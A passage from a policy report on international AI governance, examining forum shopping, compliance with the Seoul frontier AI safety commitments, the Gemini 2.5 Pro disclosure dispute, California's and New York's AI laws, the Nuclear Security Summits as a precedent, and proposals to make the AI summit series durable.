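- **Creating a new one.** China founded WAICO, and Macron called the Paris meeting after the G7 had failed to agree on common rules.
- **Working in several at once, to make them compete.** Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, though it may simply want good relations with both sides.

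Powerful states are better than weak ones at moving an issue to a forum that favors them. Most of the successful cases that Cihon and colleagues found were American. In one, rich countries moved the question of intellectual property in trade from the UN's trade and development conference, where poorer countries had more influence, to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing states.

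Weaker states can sometimes choose their forum too. Oweke notes that developing countries that disliked the tax rules negotiated at the OECD have started work on a tax convention at the UN, where each of them has a vote. Companies also choose between forums. Leading AI firms sent people to the OECD's expert group on AI, but Cihon and colleagues observed that they did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

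Forum shopping does most harm when it gives a government an excuse. If British negotiators at the G20 in 2027 ask for independent testing of frontier models, a reluctant member could answer that it already supports the Carolina Principles, attends the Global Dialogue and signed the New Delhi declaration. None of those requires testing, but together they could make the member look committed. Cihon and colleagues note that governments may deliberately move an issue to a weak forum to satisfy voters who want action. Each new summit with a vague declaration gives them another such forum.

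The freedom to choose a forum also lets governments escape a veto. Canada was forum shopping when it took landmines out of Geneva, and few people who support the ban regret it, so condemning every change of forum makes little sense. A better test is whether participants commit to more in the new forum than they did in the old one. The Ottawa treaty passes easily because it banned landmines, whereas Geneva had only tightened restrictions on them. The Paris Call passes on outside testing but not on risk thresholds. A summit that produces weaker commitments than those already in place may still be harmless, unless governments start to cite it as a reason to ignore the stricter ones.

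### One central body or many?

If duplication and forum shopping come from having too many forums, the obvious solution is a single organisation for AI. Cihon and colleagues compared that idea with the record of other international bodies and found serious arguments for and against it.

A central body can settle conflicts between goals. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged countries to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No body had authority over both the ozone and climate treaties, and governments took decades to fix the contradiction. AI could produce a similar conflict, since WAICO is supposed to encourage open-source work and a future safety agency might want developers to keep their most dangerous models closed. A strong central body also influences agreements made elsewhere. Negotiators of environmental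 treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules.

Such bodies are slow to build, however. Cihon and colleagues give figures for tariff talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. That is a very long time in AI, though the figures don't isolate the effect of size, because harder subjects also added to the time.

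A central body may also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. An AI organisation that weakened its rules to attract the United States could still end up without US membership.

If a single AI organisation came under the influence of a few companies, or stopped adapting, governments would have nowhere else to go, and its existence might discourage them from building something better. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues for having many centres, because work can continue when one of them fails. Events of the past year support that argument. The United States rejected the UN panel but stayed in the institutes' network and opened a channel with China. If one organisation had been responsible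 for all of this work, an American withdrawal could have damaged every part of it.

Having many forums does not protect them all equally from powerful interests, because a company or government with a large staff can send someone to every forum, while a small country or a charity has to pick one.

Some scholars expect scattered bodies to organise themselves over time, each taking on the work it does best. That happened in trade, but Cihon and colleagues point out that separate agreements took decades to come together in the WTO. In 2020 they recommended deciding whether AI needed a central body only after watching whether the existing bodies contradicted one another, worked together, and filled gaps without being told to.

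By late 2026 most of the possible contradictions, such as those between the two sets of testing guidance, had not yet occurred. Cooperation had improved on paper. The Global Dialogue is meant to connect other forums, but the UN can't make the G20 or the institutes' network follow its lead.

Governments have filled some gaps in coordination but not others. When incidents in the summer showed that they had no way to warn a rival government, the United States and China agreed to create one within months, without a central body. Nobody has filled the gap in verification. More forums will not supply inspectors or access to unreleased models, and a central organisation would not have them either until governments and companies agreed to provide them.

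## Whether summit promises are kept and summits can be made to last

The case for summits also depends on governments or companies continuing what a summit starts. The safety institutes' network and the International AI Safety Report have both continued after the meetings that led to them, but they have staff, while a promise depends on the people who made it. The companies' commitments at Seoul are the easiest to check because they had a deadline and called for a public document.

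### Who published a safety framework

The 16 original signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked them at the deadline. Six had met the commitments in full, four in part and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Midas Project (2025) gave six companies failing grades and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B−. A company could evidently cover every component without doing it well. The group also thought that all the companies' risk thresholds were vague.

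Four more companies had joined by then, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, 12 of them had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other eight included Mistral AI of France and all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists neither among the published policies.

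Some of the 12 frameworks also leave out things that the companies promised at Seoul. METR recorded what each one contains, and the number falls quickly as the test gets stricter:

| What the company has published | Signatories, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 |
| A framework with capability thresholds | 9 |
| A framework with thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 |

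The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. They include several of the most important developers, so six out of 20 is a better result than it looks. Still, the promise not to build or release a model whose risks are too high was the strongest made at Seoul, and most signatories have not published a rule that covers both building and release.

The dates when companies published their frameworks are some evidence about the Seoul summit's effect. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four frameworks in September 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework in the month of the summit. By the Paris deadline, ten of the original 16 signatories had done at least part of what they promised. Magic, a start-up that signed later and already had a framework, brought the total to 11. *Third-party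 compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted 12 in May 2025, and METR's total was still 12 that December.

The number nearly tripled in the five months before the deadline and then almost stopped growing. This is good evidence that a summit deadline can make companies act, though the EU was also drafting rules that winter and some companies may have been preparing for those. Companies that missed the deadline had little reason to hurry afterwards, because the hosts of the New Delhi summit did not set a new one.

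*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. This matters more than their number suggests, because Zhipu AI's signature was the best evidence that a summit could get companies from rival countries to accept the same promises. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Chinese companies have made similar safety commitments at home, including promises to test for severe threats and be open about what their models can do. That could make a common standard easier to agree on, but without published frameworks, outsiders can't tell which thresholds these companies use, if any.

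### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed assessment, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

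Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them. Suppose a company promises to stop if a model poses an "unacceptable" risk of helping someone make a pathogen. Its managers could see alarming test results, call the risk acceptable, and continue without breaking the promise. A threshold such as "novices complete the practice task twice as often with the model as without it" would be harder to reinterpret.

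Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their risk relative to their competitors' risk. If one company releases a dangerous model, the others can argue that releasing a similar model adds little risk, and the standard falls for everybody. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

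The low percentages call for some caution. The researchers work at SaferAI, whose own earlier proposal supplied the benchmark, and a company can reasonably object that nuclear operators had decades to develop their methods. The study also measures only what the documents contain, so a company's score may not match how careful it is in practice. Outsiders often cannot tell which companies follow their frameworks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance, which would help outsiders judge this more than longer documents would.

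### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. TIME reported that Google published a short model card, the document in which it usually describes such tests, 22 days later and a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations on 28 April. The longer document mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Fortune (2025) asked Google whether the British or American institute had tested the model but had not received an answer.

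In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, asked the company to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say who outside the company had tested each release and when. Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025) reports Google's reply that it was keeping its public commitments and that the British institute had tested the model. Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

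A Google manager had said in April that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow the full launch. This was a weak excuse, since the company had already opened the model to hundreds of millions of free users. But the terms of the Seoul commitments helped Google. They require companies to assess a model before deployment, which Google said it had done, but they set no date for publishing the results and call for outside tests only "as appropriate". The parliamentarians' case was strongest on the promise to explain how outsiders take part, because Google named the British institute and three other testers only after journalists had pressed it, five months after the release.

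Nobody had the job of deciding who was right. The commitments don't provide for complaints, and the next summit's hosts had no duty to take one up. Campaigners, politicians and reporters took on that job instead, and they chose Google partly for convenience. The director of PauseAI UK told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 by the time of the letter.

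### From promises to law

California has since dealt with much of this dispute by statute. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that a company deploys a model when it makes it available for others to use. Publishing the summary 22 days after a release to the general public would therefore probably break the law, whatever the company called the release.

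The EU and New York have adopted similar duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from an American think tank, compared these rules with the Seoul commitments:

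| Duty | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it | Give it to the EU's AI Office | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it |
| Outside evaluation | Explain outsiders' role, if any | Required, with two exceptions | Disclose whether outsiders took part | Disclose whether outsiders took part |
| Serious incidents | No reporting duty | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
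| Whistleblowers | No protection | Protection | Protection | No protection |

The laws go well beyond the Seoul commitments on incidents, but those in California and New York ended up close to them on outside evaluation. Drafts in both states required it at one point, but legislators removed the requirement before the final text. Illinois kept a firm requirement in a July 2026 law, with annual audits of large developers from 2028.

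These laws can also apply to companies that ignored the Seoul deadline. Mistral did not publish a framework for the Paris summit, but it signed the EU's code, so it has to give one to the AI Office.

California's SB 53 covers large developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of that revenue. A month's lead over a competitor could be worth far more than $1 million, so a developer might break the law even if it expected to pay the fine. The embarrassment of a public finding may deter a company more than the fine, and a state attorney general is harder to ignore than a campaign group.

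SB 53 also creates a problem by making companies follow their own frameworks. A developer that promises to halt at a clear threshold can break the law by carrying on, while a promise to "consider" the risks is hard to break. The law could therefore punish the more careful company and encourage vague drafting. It partly guards against this by making developers publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so they can't quietly remove a strict promise.

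### Did the summit cause the laws?

The order of events suggests that Seoul was at most one influence. EU negotiators settled the AI Act's duties for powerful models in December 2023, five months before the summit. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and convened a group of experts, whose report shaped SB 53, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. METR had already proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the Seoul commitments drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted before the summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

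There is also some evidence that the summits influenced later rules. The EU's code of practice was finished more than a year after the Seoul summit, and Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that it had built on summit commitments. Brookings described California's SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate promises into something officials could enforce. The bill's best-documented link to a summit is through the International AI Safety Report. The Assembly committee used the Report's categories of risk and its account of the evidence dilemma to explain why the bill was needed.

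CSIS attributes the resemblance to coevolution, in which the same people and companies shaped several sets of rules at about the same time. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then led a group that worked on the EU's code, while also chairing the Safety Report. Because the groups behind these texts overlapped, the texts would probably have been similar even without the summit in Korea.

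Most plausibly, the Seoul summit spread an existing practice from a few companies to about a dozen, which made it easier for legislators to present a legal duty as normal. To show a larger effect, researchers would need drafting records that credit the commitments, or evidence that companies stopped opposing a rule because they had already accepted it at Seoul. Without such evidence, it would be wrong to count the laws as summit achievements, though the summit may well have made them easier to pass.

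### Scoring the promises of governments

Governments' promises are harder to check, because they often set no deadline and call for no document. The best-known method comes from the G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto. After each summit, researchers list the leaders' commitments, select some of the most important, and check what each member did about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite.

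The researchers average the scores and convert them to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2. The G7 has eight scores for each promise, including one for the EU. If five members comply fully, two partly and one not at all, the average is (5 − 1) ÷ 8 = 0.5, which converts to 75%. The long-run average is about three quarters for the G7 and a little lower for the G20, which is better than many people expect. A score of 75% does not mean that members carried out three quarters of what they promised, because the score would still be 50% if every member did only part of the work on every promise.

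The scale also rewards easy promises, so a government could get a high score by promising less. All the G7 members would earn +1 for the Hiroshima AI Process, because their leaders had only asked ministers to set it up by the end of 2023. A promise that no G7 developer would release an untested model would have been worth far more, but far harder to keep.

The Seoul ministers' work on shared risk thresholds shows how a score can hide a failure. If each of the 27 countries had paid for a little research and none had proposed a threshold, a scorer could fairly give them all 0, which is equivalent to 50%. But shared thresholds are useful only if governments agree on them, so half-finished national research would place no new limits on developers.

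A high score does not show that the summit caused the action either. France would probably have spent money on AI in 2025 even without a summit promise. The scores are most useful for comparing similar promises over time, or for finding members that repeatedly fail to act. For AI safety, checking whether a particular action happened by a particular date would be more informative, and an earlier series of summits did this unusually well.

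### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Barack Obama invited leaders to Washington in April 2010 to discuss how to keep terrorists from getting the material for a nuclear bomb. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, in The Hague in 2014 and in Washington in 2016, and around 50 countries took part each time. Like the AI summits, the series had no founding treaty and depended on its hosts. The difference was that Obama had set a measurable aim, to secure the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years.

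The joint communiqués were cautious because every participant had to accept them. Individual governments made more useful promises, which diplomats called "house gifts". From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, called "gift baskets", that the others were free to ignore. No single country could block these pledges, and each government came under pressure to bring a new one to the next summit and report on what it had promised at the last.

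Ukraine agreed in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit. The last of more than 200 kilograms left in March 2012, days before the Seoul summit. In 2014 Japan promised to send away all the highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium at one research facility, and by the 2016 summit more than 500 kilograms had gone. Obama said in 2016 that countries had made about 260 specific commitments and carried out three quarters of them. By his count, they had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of material at over 50 sites in 30 countries, enough for about 150 bombs.

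The summits weren't responsible for all of that. The United States had run a programme to remove such material since 2004, and Russia was taking back fuel that the Soviet Union had supplied. But the dates of the Ukrainian and Japanese shipments suggest that the summits sped up the removals, since leaders had a good reason to get shipments out before they met.

The series had much less effect on the countries with the most material. Russia announced in late 2014, after annexing Crimea, that it would not help prepare the 2016 summit, and it did not attend. It complained that the host and a limited group of guests were trying to direct the work of bodies with wider membership. Russia and the United States hold most of the world's bomb material, much of it in military stocks that the pledges hardly covered. The summits worked best on small civilian stocks in countries that were willing to give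 them up.

In 2016 Obama and the other leaders adopted plans for five existing bodies to take over the work when the summit series ended: the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two partnerships of governments on nuclear terrorism and weapons materials. Officials from a group of participating states agreed to keep meeting. That May, an important treaty amendment on protecting nuclear material took effect after enough states had ratified it, a process that took almost 11 years.

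The work continued after the handover, but with less pressure on national leaders, because an annual meeting of officials in Vienna gives a president much less reason to act than a summit does. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that rates countries' nuclear security, found in 2020 that progress had slowed sharply, and in 2023 that conditions were getting worse in dozens of countries and areas. The end of the summits was not necessarily the main cause, since relations between the great powers had deteriorated over the same years.

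### What would work for AI

AI summits could copy the national pledges that came with deadlines. At Geneva, for example, Japan could promise to help two African governments set up incident response teams before the 2028 summit, or Britain could promise that Kenya's institute would be able to run a joint test on its own machines by then. Companies could promise to publish measurable thresholds by the same date. Anyone could check whether these promises were kept, and no government could veto them.

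The method is less suited to limiting what developers build. Once uranium is shipped out of Ukraine, the country no longer has it, but a company that deletes a dangerous model may have kept a copy, and a competitor may build the same thing a few months later. Japan also gave up material it could do without, while a frontier model can be a company's main product. Voluntary pledges would probably produce more teams, tests and reports without changing the hardest decisions in Washington and Beijing.

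The work of the AI summits would also be harder to hand over. The nuclear summits could rely on the IAEA, which already had inspectors and a mandate for nuclear security. For AI, the institutes' network could take over work on tests, the OECD could collect company reports, and the UN could follow up pledges on training. Only regulators in places that have passed laws could take over checking whether companies obey their own thresholds.

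### Five proposals for a lasting series

If no institution can take over from the summits, they need to become more reliable. Velasco and colleagues proposed five changes in a memo dated 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. The 30 authors included Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on Bletchley and helped negotiate the Seoul texts, along with researchers from China and Google DeepMind. They did not all agree with every recommendation.

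| Proposal | Main drawback | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core countries bid to host and vote on the bids, with regions taking turns and two years' notice | Bidding favours rich countries and can cause quarrels | Hosts are known for 2027 and 2028, without a vote among core countries |
| A small staff stays on from one summit to the next | It needs steady funding and may react more slowly than a host's own team | Each host still uses its own officials |
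| A core group negotiates on advanced AI, and a wider group discusses AI's public benefits | The core group may look like a rich countries' club | Each host still chooses all the guests |
| Three successive hosts plan together | The largest of the three may dominate, and each has less freedom | Neighbouring hosts cooperate, without a published joint agenda |
| A yearly summit, with a technical meeting of the core group in between | It creates two classes of participant and more work | Geneva comes 16 months after New Delhi, with no interim meeting of a core group |

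#### Choosing hosts

Hosts have adopted the least demanding part of the first proposal, which is giving advance notice. They have also alternated between Europe and Asia without any formal rule, in the order Britain, South Korea, France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. No host has come from Africa or the Americas.

Under the memo's rule, only members of the core group could bid to host. That would have made it difficult to choose Switzerland for 2027, because it was not on the suggested list of members, which had 15 countries and the EU. Yet Velasco and colleagues also wanted neutral venues, to help bring in the major AI powers, and few countries have a stronger claim to neutrality than Switzerland. A simple improvement would be to let any willing country bid and have the core group vote.

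#### Keeping a small staff

The proposed staff would combine a few permanent people with a team from each host. They could keep records, help a less experienced host and remind governments what they had promised. Velasco and colleagues preferred this to a full secretariat, which would need long negotiations over money and control. Attaching the staff to an existing organisation would save effort, but some governments might not be members. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD and might not trust people who worked there.

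Most organisations set up a secretariat first and hold summits later. The AI series would do the reverse, which lets governments judge whether the meetings are worth having before paying for an office. But promises from early summits may be forgotten in the meantime, as the Seoul thresholds already have been. A secretariat therefore seems the most urgent of the five changes, and a team of five or ten people would cost little compared with the 6 million francs that Switzerland expects to spend on the main event.

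#### Separating two groups of participants

Under the two-track plan, the United States, China, India and the EU would be among the members of a core group, with leading companies probably attending as observers. The core group would set its own agenda on advanced AI. The host would choose the other subjects and invite a much larger group to discuss them. A host such as India could then talk about access and growth without pushing safety out of the programme.

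It also brings the problem of exclusion into the summit itself. Countries outside the core would discuss benefits while the core negotiated over dangers that affect everyone. Velasco and colleagues suggested criteria for the core, such as national AI capabilities and jurisdiction over leading developers, and would review them periodically. Governments that didn't meet the criteria would still question who had set them. The founders could reserve a few seats for other regions, which would make the group somewhat slower but give it a better answer to that complaint.

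#### Planning three summits together

A group of three hosts (a "troika") would keep a shared plan for several years. The G20 uses a similar arrangement. Successive hosts already work together, but they lack a shared list of unfinished work.

The memo's design might not have saved the work on thresholds. A retained staff would have put that work on the Paris agenda, and the troika of South Korea, France and India would have had to discuss it, but the core group would also have had to support it. China had not signed the ministers' text at Seoul, and the new American administration came to Paris to talk about opportunity, so the two countries might well have dropped the subject. Even so, someone would have had to propose dropping it in front of the others, whereas in Paris the hosts could leave it out.

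Velasco and colleagues recognised this limit, as they thought that governments' political will mattered more than any particular structure and that too many rules could weaken it. A president may put great effort into a summit because it shows off the country and its priorities. If a committee fixed the programme, the president might send a minister instead, and other leaders might do the same. This is a good reason to set rules for hosts only on a few unfinished promises and let them decide everything else.

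#### Meeting often enough

The memo treated the rapid pace of the early summits as a strength but raised concerns about the strain of holding one every six months. That strain has gone because the summits are now further apart. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley, Paris almost nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will follow 16 months after New Delhi. At the rate the UN panel cited, the software tasks that AI can complete will become 5 to 16 times as long between those two summits.

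An interim meeting of technical experts and ministers could review new evidence and check on old promises without the cost of a summit. Because it would overlap with the institutes' network, it would make sense to hold it alongside the network's meetings, provided that governments found a way to include China.

#### A progress report

Some follow-up needs no new structure. Before the Paris meeting, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* argued that the credibility of the summit series depended on fulfilling the core promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. It asked for progress updates on the safety frameworks, the Safety Report and the institutes' network.

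In June 2027, Switzerland could publish, without anyone's consent, a table showing which of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have a framework, when they last changed it, and whether anyone outside the company has checked that they follow it. It could also ask the 27 countries that promised shared thresholds what became of that promise.
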